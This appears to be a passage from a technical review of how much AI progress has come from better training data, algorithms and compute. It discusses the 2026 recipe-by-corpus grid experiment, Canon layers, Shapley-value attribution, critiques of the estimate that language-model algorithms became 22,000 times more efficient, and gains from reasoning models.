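The winning filter is a simple classifier that looks at words and short phrases. Li and colleagues trained it to tell ordinary web pages from two kinds of good examples: answers to instructions, and popular posts from a Reddit forum where people explain things in plain language. With a 7-billion-parameter model, this filter scored 41.0, while the same kind of classifier scored only 35.7 when its good examples came from Wikipedia. The most useful text was therefore text that read like an answer to a question, which is also what most benchmarks test. This fits the argument that better data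 partly means text closer to the test.

A 7-billion-parameter model trained on 2.6 trillion tokens, mostly from this filtered text, scored 64% on MMLU. Chinchilla had scored 67.5% in 2022 with more than five times the compute.

Li and colleagues also found that the best choice of text mostly didn't depend on the model. The datasets ranked in much the same order for larger models as for smaller ones, and for two other architectures, one modelled on Google's Gemma and one on Mamba, a recurrent design. But the size of the benefit can vary even when the ranking doesn't. In one test, filtering added 3.8 points on MMLU when the learning rate (the size of the training steps) was low, and 12.8 points when it was high. Li and colleagues call filtering and the higher learning rate "orthogonal" improvements, even though the benefit of filtering more than tripled at the higher rate. MMLU may exaggerate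 the difference, because a weak model scores about 25% by guessing and has to become fairly good before any improvement shows.

### Seven recipes and seven corpora

In 2026, two researchers ran a fuller version of the test proposed the year before. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they picked one published model recipe and one public text dataset. The recipes range from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, and the datasets range from OpenWebText, a copy of GPT-2's training data, to the heavily filtered UltraFineWeb. The researchers trained all 49 combinations with the same compute, 3.16 × 10¹⁸ operations, and used other amounts between 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁹ to measure how scores rise with compute.

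A model recipe here includes the architecture, the optimizer, the learning-rate schedule and the initial weights. Every run used passages of the same length and the same tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. For each combination and budget, the experimenters searched for the best split between parameters and tokens and tuned the learning rates.

They compared the models by their average score on ten fairly easy benchmarks, most of them multiple-choice. They could not use loss, because a model usually does best at predicting text that resembles its training data. They calculated compute-equivalent gains from the compute needed to reach a given score.

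At the largest budget, six years of new corpora produced a 12.0-fold gain, and six years of new recipes produced a 3.7-fold gain. An additive model, in which each recipe and each corpus contributes a fixed number of points, explained 88% of the variance in the 49 scores. The experimenters concluded that the two kinds of improvement are mostly independent.

### Why the gains overlap

Their own figures for compute are harder to square with independence:

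| Change from 2019 to 2025 | Gain per year | Gain over six years |
|---|---|---|
| Newer recipe | 1.24 | 3.6 |
| Newer text | 1.51 | 12 |
| Both, if the gains multiplied | 1.87 | 43 |
| Both, as measured | 1.57 | 15 |

Independent gains in compute should multiply. A recipe that needs a quarter of the compute should still need only a quarter of it after someone improves the text. Here the joint gain is about a third of the product. Measurement error could account for some of the gap, but probably not all of it. Taking the low end of the experimenters' error ranges for the separate gains and the high end for the joint gain still leaves 26 against 20. (They warn that the true uncertainty for the recipes is larger than these ranges.)

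Because the gains overlap, the credit each change gets depends on which comes first. A developer who adopted the 2025 text first would gain a factor of 12 from it and then only about 1.3 from the newer recipe. If the recipe came first, it would give a factor of 3.6 and the text about 4. The text contributes more in either order, but only slightly more when the recipe comes first.

Two gains can add up in points even though their combined value in compute is less than the product of their separate values. Suppose an old model on old text scores 30, and would score 34 with four times the compute, 38 with eight times and 42 with sixteen times. New text and a new recipe each raise the score by 4 points, so each is worth four times the compute. If the points add up, the two together give 38, which the old model on old text reaches with eight times the compute. The joint gain is therefore eightfold,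 rather than the sixteenfold gain (4 × 4) that multiplying the separate gains would give.

This happens when scores rise faster as compute grows, as they often do for small models that have just started to beat random guessing. If every doubling of compute added the same number of points, gains that add in points would multiply when converted to compute.

The 88% is also weaker evidence against interaction than it seems. In an invented example, an old model scores 50 on old text and 60 on new text, while a new model scores 55 on old text and 73 on new text. Changing both adds 23 points, and 8 of those, more than a third, are beyond the sum of the separate gains. An additive model would still explain 95% of the variance, because most of the spread comes from the separate effects. In the real grid, the unexplained 12% contains both interaction and noise, which can't be separated because each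 cell was a single run.

Some of the overlap may be real, because cleaner text can remove a problem that a newer recipe would have solved. The experimenters' version of the GPT-3 recipe became unstable when trained on the Pile, a mixture of 22 sources that include medical papers, computer code and patents. Later recipes include several changes that keep training stable, and these presumably help most with text like this.

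### What counts as data in the grid

The corpora in the grid grew enormously between 2019 and 2025, but the experiment hardly tests the value of more text. By Chinchilla's rule of 20 tokens per parameter, 10¹⁹ operations are enough to train a model with about 290 million parameters on 5.8 billion tokens. OpenWebText, the oldest and smallest corpus, has about 9 billion. At a ratio close to Chinchilla's, it was therefore large enough for even the largest runs, and the twelvefold gain came from the kind of text rather than the amount.

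Most of the newer corpora are also selections from the same public archive, Common Crawl. Researchers usually developed the filters by training small models on different selections and seeing which did best, so better filtering could fairly be called an algorithmic improvement. It can also only select from a finite supply of existing pages.

A different set of benchmarks could also rank the corpora differently and change the factor of 12. In the grid, the Pile did much worse than OpenWebText, although it was newer and far more varied. The ten benchmarks consist mainly of questions in ordinary English, so learning about patents or programming does little to raise a model's score.

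The experimenters give reasons why their result may understate the value of work on models. They suggest that the main benefit of that work has been to make larger training runs possible. As models, text passages and clusters of chips grow, gradients can explode and memory can run out, and much research has gone into preventing this. A run of 10¹⁹ operations is too small to have these problems. The grid also leaves out better tokenizers and reductions in the compute needed to run a trained model.

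They also suspect that better text matters less to larger models, which have enough capacity to absorb some rubbish. A strict filter may even hurt a larger model by leaving so little text that the same pages are repeated dozens of times in training. But one comparison at a much larger scale suggests that the benefit of better text doesn't disappear. Allen-Zhu cites tests in which Nvidia trained models with 8 billion parameters on a trillion tokens each, using nearly 5,000 times the compute of the grid's largest runs. The model trained on Nvidia's own corpus, Nemotron-CC, averaged 60.1 across ten benchmarks, compared with 57.0 for the model trained on Li and colleagues' corpus and 53.2 for one trained on FineWeb-Edu, another filtered corpus. The choice of text still made a difference of nearly 7 points, though Nvidia had an interest in the outcome.

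The grid also stops at 2025. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) report in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss of OpenAI's models has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than in the preceding years, so the relative contributions of recipe and text may have changed since the grid ends.

### Whether better text changes the exponents

Running the grid at a few sizes can't show how the value of better text changes over a wide range of sizes. In *How Text Quality Interventions Reshape Neural Scaling Laws for LLMs*, Ardalani, Kang and colleagues (2026) prepared 23 versions of a web corpus, 14 by filtering it and nine by having a language model rewrite it, for instance as textbook chapters or as questions and answers. They then trained more than 2,000 models with 100 million to 8 billion parameters and fitted a Chinchilla-type formula to the results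 for each version.

Hestness and colleagues had found that changing the architecture usually doesn't change the exponent. According to Ardalani and colleagues, changing the text changes both the exponents and the coefficients, so a corpus that does best in small experiments can do worse than others in large ones. The best number of tokens per parameter also varied by orders of magnitude between corpora, so a fair comparison has to allow each corpus its own ratio, as the grid did.

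The individual constants are less reliable than the overall pattern. Some fitted values of E, the loss of a perfect model, are as low as 10⁻⁴⁵. This would mean that a perfect model could predict every next word, which is impossible for real text. The coefficients and exponents also rise and fall together, with rank correlations of 0.88 to 0.97, as often happens when a larger coefficient and a steeper exponent can nearly cancel out. The curves may still describe the measured range well, but it is risky to extend them beyond it or to draw strong conclusions from a single exponent.

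This conflicts to some extent with Li and colleagues' finding that datasets rank similarly with small and large models. Li and colleagues compared benchmark scores, mostly increasing text and model size together. Ardalani and colleagues compared losses and varied text and model size separately, which gives the ranking more chances to change. Neither group found that choosing pages by PageRank alone improved on the unfiltered text.

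Models trained on a mixture of rewritten and original pages did better than models trained on either kind alone, and the best proportions changed as models and compute grew.

### A small change that showed up in long runs

Allen-Zhu's experiments approach scale from the side of the architecture. They test Canon layers, which give each position in a text direct access to the three tokens before it. If h_t is the list of numbers that the network holds for token t, a Canon layer replaces it with

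h′_t = h_t + w₀h_t + w₁h_(t−1) + w₂h_(t−2) + w₃h_(t−3),

where training sets a separate group of weights w for each entry in the list. This is a convolution four tokens wide, so it builds into a Transformer the old assumption that neighbours belong together.

Suppose a story mentions "Harry Potter" and later "Harry" again. To predict "Potter", the model has to find the earlier "Harry" and look at the word after it. A Canon layer can copy "Harry" into the position of "Potter" in one step. At the second "Harry", attention can then search for that copy and find "Potter" in the same place. A Transformer can learn to do this with attention alone, but it has to use some of that attention to move information by a single word.

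In an earlier study, Allen-Zhu trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. Most differences between architectures disappeared once every model had a well-chosen learning rate, and the gain from Canon layers was generally smaller than the variation between repeated runs. The new study has 64 runs, using models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters trained on 1 to 2 trillion tokens. Sixteen of the runs compare a standard Transformer, built like Meta's Llama, with the same network plus Canon layers.

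| Setting | Average of 13 benchmarks, standard → Canon | MMLU, standard → Canon | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion parameters, 1 trillion tokens | 57.7 → 58.9 | 44.5 → 47.0 | 25% |
| 1.3 billion parameters, 2 trillion tokens | 57.7 → 58.7 | 45.5 → 46.8 | 37% |
| 3 billion parameters, 1 trillion tokens | 62.3 → 63.8 | 53.2 → 56.1 | 32% |
| 8 billion parameters, 1 trillion tokens | 66.9 → 67.7 | 60.6 → 62.4 | 28% |

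The last column shows how much earlier the Canon model reached the standard model's final MMLU score. Allen-Zhu trained every network at two learning rates. In all four settings, even the worse Canon run beat the better standard run on the 13-benchmark average, so a poorly tuned baseline is unlikely to explain the result. The Canon models also applied their position encoding to only a quarter as many numbers as usual, so the gain reflects both changes.

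A 28% saving is equivalent to having about 1.4 times the compute, a larger gain than new recipes brought in a typical year in the grid. Canon layers add less than 0.2% to the parameter count, but their first version slowed training by about 13%, which would reduce the time saved to roughly 20%. A faster version slowed a test model by only 2% to 3%.

These results don't establish that the architecture helps only when there is a lot of data. The 8-billion-parameter runs also differ from the earlier study in model size. The 1.3-billion-parameter runs keep the size fixed, but Allen-Zhu switched to a better corpus and used ten times as many tokens, and says the results can't separate the effects of these two changes.

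The first two rows of the table give a cleaner comparison because the model size and corpus stay the same while the number of tokens doubles. The benefit of Canon layers fell from 1.2 to 1.0 points on the average score and from 2.5 to 1.3 on MMLU. The estimated token saving rose, but it is noisy at this model size and ranges from about 21% to 46% depending on how one reads the curves. The longer runs also used larger batches and a partly different set of learning rates. There is therefore no good evidence that adding text beyond a trillion tokens makes Canon layers more valuable. The benefit may also have existed at 100 billion tokens but been too small to distinguish from noise.

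Canon layers also show how two improvements can overlap for an identifiable reason. Allen-Zhu added them to two recurrent networks with fixed-size memories. Gated linear attention lets old memories fade and adds new ones, while Gated DeltaNet also corrects stored ones. All four networks below had 1.3 billion parameters and were trained on a trillion tokens.

| Average of 13 benchmarks | Without added Canon layers | With added Canon layers |
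|---|---|---|
| Gated linear attention | 56.9 | 59.7 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 58.0 | 59.4 |

Used alone, the correction rule adds 1.1 points and the Canon layers add 2.8. Together they add 2.5, less than the Canon layers alone. Allen-Zhu's explanation is that the correction rule had mostly been helping the network use neighbouring tokens, which Canon layers do directly. At 3 and 8 billion parameters, the two networks were also within 0.3 points of each other once both had Canon layers.

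Benchmark averages can miss much larger differences between architectures. Allen-Zhu gave each model five sentences stating people's birth years, scattered through 2,000 tokens of unrelated Wikipedia text, and asked for the first person's birth year. An 8-billion-parameter Gated DeltaNet with Canon layers answered correctly 68.2% of the time, and a Transformer with Canon layers 98.2%. Yet the same Gated DeltaNet had scored slightly higher than the Transformer on the 13 benchmarks, 67.9 against 67.1. Those benchmarks mostly test knowledge stored in a model's weights, as many of the easy questions in the 2026 grid probably do. The grid's factor of 3.7 may therefore leave out much of the benefit of newer architectures.

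## Dividing the credit among algorithms, data and compute

Several researchers have tried to estimate how much of the improvement since AlexNet came from better methods, more data and more compute. Compute grew the most. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, cite an estimate that the largest training runs of 2018 used 300,000 times as much compute as those of 2012.

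### Matching AlexNet with less compute

Hernandez and Brown retrained later published networks, mostly from open-source code, and counted the training operations each needed to reach AlexNet's top-5 accuracy of 79.1% on ImageNet. The lowest count fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, halving about every 16 months. Moore's law, the long-run rate of improvement in computer chips, would have given an 11-fold improvement over the same years.

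The saving is the product of two factors: fewer passes through the images, and fewer operations per pass.

| Network | Saving in passes | Saving in operations per pass | Total saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 11 | 0.38 | 4.3 |
| MobileNet | 8.2 | 1.35 | 11 |
| ShuffleNet v2 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 25 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 22 | 2.0 | 44 |

GoogLeNet needed more than twice AlexNet's arithmetic per image but learned from far fewer passes. EfficientNet-B0 needed only 4 passes, compared with AlexNet's 90.

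All these networks trained on the same ImageNet photographs, so none of the 44-fold gain came from more data, but it reflects changes in the training recipe as well as the architecture. For every network except AlexNet, Hernandez and Brown lowered the step size smoothly instead of in sudden drops, and this alone often raised the measured gain by a factor of two to four. The figure also depends on when AlexNet's training ended. After 62 passes through the photographs, AlexNet had 99.6% of its final accuracy, and stopping there would have reduced the gain to 30-fold.

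The choice of accuracy target matters even more. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, estimate that the compute needed halved every 7.7 months for 60% top-1 accuracy and every 0.7 months for 88%. An old network can reach an easy target with moderately more compute, but it might need an almost unlimited amount to reach a hard one. Similarly, the 44-fold figure leaves out AlexNet's own contribution because nobody knows how much compute a 2011 system would have needed to match it.

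Hernandez and Brown also combined the two trends. By 2018, efficiency had risen 25-fold and the compute used in the largest training runs had risen 300,000-fold. Multiplied together, these give a 7.5-million-fold increase in "effective compute", the compute that 2012 methods would have needed for the same results. They call this estimate speculative. It assumes that a saving measured at AlexNet's level also applies to the largest training runs.

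### Splitting a shared gain

Erdil and Besiroglu avoided choosing a single target. They fitted one formula to the published results of 124 ImageNet classifiers:

accuracy = σ(C) × σ(D), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

C rises with the logarithm of training compute, and D with the logarithm of the number of training images. Both also rise with the calendar year, which stands in for algorithms, so any steady improvement that compute and data don't explain counts as algorithmic progress. By this measure, better algorithms halved the compute needed for a given accuracy about every nine months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 25 months. Their effect on the amount of data needed was too small to distinguish from zero.

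Because the formula multiplies its two parts, the benefit of extra compute depends on the amount of data and on the year. Dividing the credit therefore requires a rule, and Erdil and Besiroglu used the Shapley value, which comes from game theory. It considers every order in which the factors could have changed, records what each factor adds when its turn comes, and takes the average. Here is an invented example with two factors:

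| Invented accuracy (%) | Little compute | Much compute |
|---|---|---|
| Old algorithm | 40 | 60 |
| New algorithm | 50 | 80 |

If compute changes first, it adds 20 points and the new algorithm then adds 20. If the algorithm changes first, it adds 10 and compute then adds 30. Averaging over the two orders gives 25 points to compute and 15 to the algorithm. Each factor gets what it would have added alone (20 for compute, 10 for the algorithm) plus half of the 10 points that appear only when both change.

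Applied to well-known networks, the rule gives these shares of the improvement:

| From → to | Algorithms | Compute | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet → ResNet-50 | 65% | 35% | none |
| AlexNet → Big Transfer's largest ResNet | 41% | 47% | 12% |
| AlexNet → ViT-e, a very large vision transformer | 42% | 44% | 15% |
| ResNet-50 → ViT-e | 34% | 41% | 25% |

Over the whole period, algorithms and compute contributed about equally. Algorithms contributed most in the early years, when everyone trained on the same 1.2 million images, and data's share became noticeable only after researchers moved to larger sets. The formula probably understates data's share, because JFT-300M's benefits appeared only with much longer training, which the formula counts as compute.

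The shares hardly change when Erdil and Besiroglu measure accuracy in log odds instead of percentage points, but they do depend on the list of factors. Suppose a new algorithm and a very large training run together produce a gain of 30 points, and neither helps without the other. The Shapley value gives each 15 points. If we count the large run as two factors, faster chips and a bigger budget, and both are necessary for any gain, each of the three factors gets 10 points. The algorithm's share falls from a half to a third even though the history is the same. Experiments can show that a gain requires two ingredients together, but how to divide the credit between them is a matter of convention.

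### How language models became 22,000 times more efficient

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, applied a similar method to about 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. They used each model's published score for predicting text from Wikipedia or from the Penn Treebank, a collection of annotated English text. Their starting point was the Chinchilla formula, usually without its constant E. They let each passing year have the same effect as a larger model and a larger training set:

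L = A/(N × e^(g × t))^a + B/(D × e^(h × t))^b

Here t is the number of years since a reference date, and g and h are the rates at which better algorithms make parameters and text more useful. Training compute is roughly proportional to N × D, so better algorithms reduce the compute needed at a rate of g + h. For example, if g were 0.3 and h were 0.7, the compute needed would fall by a factor of e¹ ≈ 2.7 a year, halving every 8.3 months.

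In the conference version, Ho and colleagues report a halving time of about 7.5 months when they pool several variants of the formula. The nine years from 2014 to 2023 (later accounts often give the starting date as 2012) contain 14.4 such periods, which implies a gain of about 22,000-fold (2^14.4). Ho and colleagues call this a naive extrapolation and note that their data don't directly show a gain of even 10,000-fold. Their interval for the halving time runs from about 2 to 22 months, which corresponds to nine-year gains ranging from an implausible 10¹⁶-fold down to only about 30-fold.

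The physical compute that developers used grew about a million-fold over the same years. Multiplying this by the gain from better algorithms gives a 22-billion-fold increase in effective compute, of which physical compute accounts for 58% on a logarithmic scale. A Shapley analysis gives scale a larger share, attributing 60% to 95% of the improvement to larger models and more text.

| From → to | Larger models | More text | Better use of text |
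|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network, 2012 → GPT-3 | 50% | 26% | 24% |
| LSTM, 2016 → Transformer, 2018 | 83% | 0% | 18% |
| Transformer, 2018 → GPT-2, 2019 | 57% | 38% | 5% |

The second row shows a weakness of the method. Algorithms get only 18% of the credit, although the row covers what was probably the field's most important change of architecture. The formula has no term for architecture and assumes that efficiency improves by the same factor in every two-year period. When Ho and colleagues added a separate term for Transformers, they found that switching to them was equivalent to using 9.6 times the compute, with an interval of 4.3 to 34.5.

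### Labs choose their own compute

The formula also assumes that all laboratories in a given year have equally good algorithms. In *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, Whitfill (2025) objects that the quality of algorithms varies between laboratories and probably influences how much data and compute each one decides to use.

Suppose that in the same year, a laboratory with good algorithms trains a model on 1 billion words, and one with poor algorithms trains on 10 billion and gets the same loss. A statistical fit to these two models would show no benefit from ten times the text, so it would overstate how much of the improvement over time came from better algorithms. If the laboratory with better algorithms also trains on more text, the fit would instead understate algorithmic progress, because it would count part of the algorithms' effect as an effect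 of the text.

Whitfill simulated the effect of a correlation between hidden algorithmic quality and dataset size, using the dates and dataset sizes from Ho and colleagues' collection. The true rate of progress in the simulations was 45% a year. The estimated rate was 16.5% with a correlation of 0.5 and 93% with a correlation of −0.5.

The direction of the bias in the real data is uncertain, but Whitfill points out that the exponent for training data is around 0.37 in experiments that keep the algorithm fixed, compared with around 0.04 in Ho and colleagues' fit. The estimated rate of progress is the yearly improvement divided by this exponent, so it could be about nine times too high.

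Taken literally, that correction would shrink the 22,000-fold gain to about threefold, since 22,000^(1/9) ≈ 3. That seems implausibly small, because replacing LSTMs with Transformers produced a larger gain in controlled experiments. Whitfill warns that the two exponents could differ for many other reasons. One may be the omission of the constant E, which would flatten the fitted curve. If the omission also lowered the yearly improvement by the same proportion, it would not affect the estimated rate of progress, and Ho and colleagues found that including E left their halving times almost unchanged. The size of the bias is therefore unknown, but Anson Ho, the paper's first author, wrote for Epoch AI in February 2026 that the objection was "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

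### One change that looks like steady progress

Another objection builds on the finding that the Transformer's lead over the LSTM grows with compute. In a hypothetical example from *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Byrnes, 2026), the Transformer is N times as efficient as the LSTM at the scale of 2018 and 10N times as efficient at the scale of 2025. Developers switch to the Transformer in 2018 and after that only enlarge their models. Efficiency measured against the LSTM still rises tenfold by 2025, although the algorithm has not changed since the switch.

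Gundlach and colleagues calculate how much the measured rate of progress depends on the model used for comparison. They take a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts Transformers, in which each token passes through only a few of many parallel sub-networks. The series becomes about 63% more efficient every year relative to LSTMs, but it is always twice as efficient as ordinary Transformers, so its rate of progress relative to them is zero.

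In one reconstruction of the years up to 2023, the switch to Transformers and the later rebalancing of model size and training text account for 88% of the gain from better algorithms, measured on a logarithmic scale. A researcher limited to 10¹⁶ operations might have seen a total gain of only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold that Moore's law would give in ten years. How much algorithms improved therefore depends on how much compute a researcher has.

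Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) refines the argument with figures from an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' paper. In that version, the estimated efficiency gain from 2017 to 2025 was 21,400-fold with the actual growth in compute, but only 155-fold with compute held at 10¹⁸ operations. With compute fixed, efficiency would have doubled every 13 months instead of every 7, and almost all of that gain would have come from the Transformer.

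Forethought thinks the dependence on scale may be even stronger. Gundlach and colleagues treat mixture of experts as a fixed twofold gain, but Forethought cites two other studies in which its advantage grew with compute. Both found growth, but their estimates of its size differ considerably, with the advantage reaching 7-fold at 10²² operations in one study and 20-fold at 10²⁰ in the other.

Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, reaches a similar conclusion from a literature review and small experiments. On a model with about 165 million parameters, three techniques that work at any scale gave a combined gain of 3.5-fold. For techniques that need large scale, such as the Transformer, the literature suggested gains of 10- to 50-fold or more. Josephson also gives the example of multi-query attention, a memory-saving technique that offered little when researchers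 tested it on small models in 2019 but became important as models grew. Josephson calls hardware and algorithms complements, so the credit can't be divided cleanly between them. More compute made the Transformer far more valuable, which in turn gave people a reason to buy more compute.

Epoch AI's February 2026 essay accepts that scale matters but doubts that it explains everything. One reason it gives is the long extrapolation from small models. Another is that AI systems improved over the preceding year without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily than an old architectural change does.

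### Data hidden inside "algorithmic progress"

Ho and colleagues count any reduction in the compute needed as algorithmic progress, and acknowledge that their method can't separate the gains from better text from the gains from better use of the same text. The language-model estimates therefore usually combine the effects of data and algorithms, which the common explanation of deep learning's rise treats as separate. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* uses a broader term that explicitly includes data quality.

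Epoch AI's essay compares GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released almost six years later. If training efficiency rose tenfold per year, it would have grown about a millionfold between the two models, but their architectures don't look different enough to explain that. The essay gives this as one reason to suspect better data, including text written by other models.

Model-written text also makes it harder to separate the contributions of data and compute, because some of the apparent improvement in data comes from compute used in an earlier training run. DistilBERT, a small language model that learned from the outputs of a larger one called BERT, kept 97% of BERT's performance with 3% of its training compute. This apparent gain of more than 30-fold leaves out the compute used to train BERT.

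Byrnes, who has no experience of training language models, tries to separate improvements to the learning algorithm from better data, software tuned to particular chips, and longer context windows. Byrnes thinks these algorithmic improvements, apart from the Transformer and the correction to model size, have probably raised compute efficiency less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30% a year.

As a check, Byrnes looks at nanochat, a small open project that matches GPT-2's score on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, and training nanochat costs $73, a fall of about 600-fold. Byrnes suggests this breakdown:

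| Source of the saving | Factor |
|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6 |
| Better learning algorithms | 5 |
| Software better tuned to the hardware | 2.5 |
| Better text | 8 |

Byrnes chose the factors to multiply to exactly 600, so the match shows only that the account is possible. Multiplying them also assumes that they don't overlap, but newer recipes and newer text overlapped heavily in the 2026 grid experiment.

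Some readers disagreed. One reply, *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, reports a gain of at least tenfold on HellaSwag, a common-sense benchmark, without training on text written by other models. This rules out such text as the cause of the gain, but not better filtering of web pages.

Estimates of the yearly gain differ partly because they measure different things. The highest comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which tracks how quickly compute requirements fall for a level of capability that has already been reached. Developers who are catching up can copy known methods and train on the outputs of stronger models, which may partly explain the high figure.

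| Source | Efficiency gain per year | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Byrnes | about 1.3 | Learning algorithms since 2018, without the Transformer or data |
| Gundlach and colleagues | about 2.1 | Model and training changes, 2012 to 2023, including the Transformer |
| Ho and colleagues | about 3 | Everything that lowers pretraining loss, including better text |
| Epoch AI's 2026 essay | about 10 (2 to 50) | Algorithms and data, including training after pretraining |
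| MIRI | about 60 | Catching up with an existing capability |

### Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

Most of these estimates cover pretraining, in which a language model learns to predict text. Since OpenAI introduced o1 in 2024, much of the improvement has come from a later stage, in which developers use reinforcement learning to reward a model for correct answers, typically in mathematics or programming. The model learns to write out long chains of reasoning before it answers.

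In August 2025, Anson Ho and Arden Berg estimated the value of this change in Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*. They fitted a curve relating the pretraining compute of OpenAI's GPT models to their scores on a benchmark. They used it to estimate how much pretraining compute a GPT model would need to match o1, and divided that by the compute of GPT-4o, the model on which o1 was probably based. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, the ratio was about 9. Other benchmarks and models gave ratios between 1 and 100, with a central estimate of around 10. The reasoning training probably added less than 20% to the training compute.

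Ho and Berg roughly separated the effect of reasoning training from that of longer thinking by comparing two versions of Anthropic's Claude. They assumed that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can answer with or without extended thinking, was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with some reasoning training added. They found that training and longer thinking contributed about equally. If the total gain is tenfold, each accounts for a factor of about 3.2, because the two factors multiply. Even without extended thinking, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as much as its predecessor, so part of the gain credited to training may also come from longer answers. Extended thinking increased the output by another 10 to 20 times.

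Estimates based on training compute leave out the compute needed to generate this extra output each time a user asks a question. Part of a tenfold gain in "efficiency" may therefore come from moving compute from training to use. The gains are also uneven. About a tenth of the benchmarks that Ho and Berg examined showed essentially no improvement, and gains tended to be larger where a program can easily check the answer, as in mathematics.

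Nobody has established how the benefit of reinforcement learning changes with model size. Forethought expects larger models to gain more, because a model has to solve some problems before it can be rewarded, and small models seem to stop improving earlier. Testing this would be difficult because reinforcement learning follows several earlier stages of training, each with its own data, and an experimenter would have to hold all of them fixed while varying model size.
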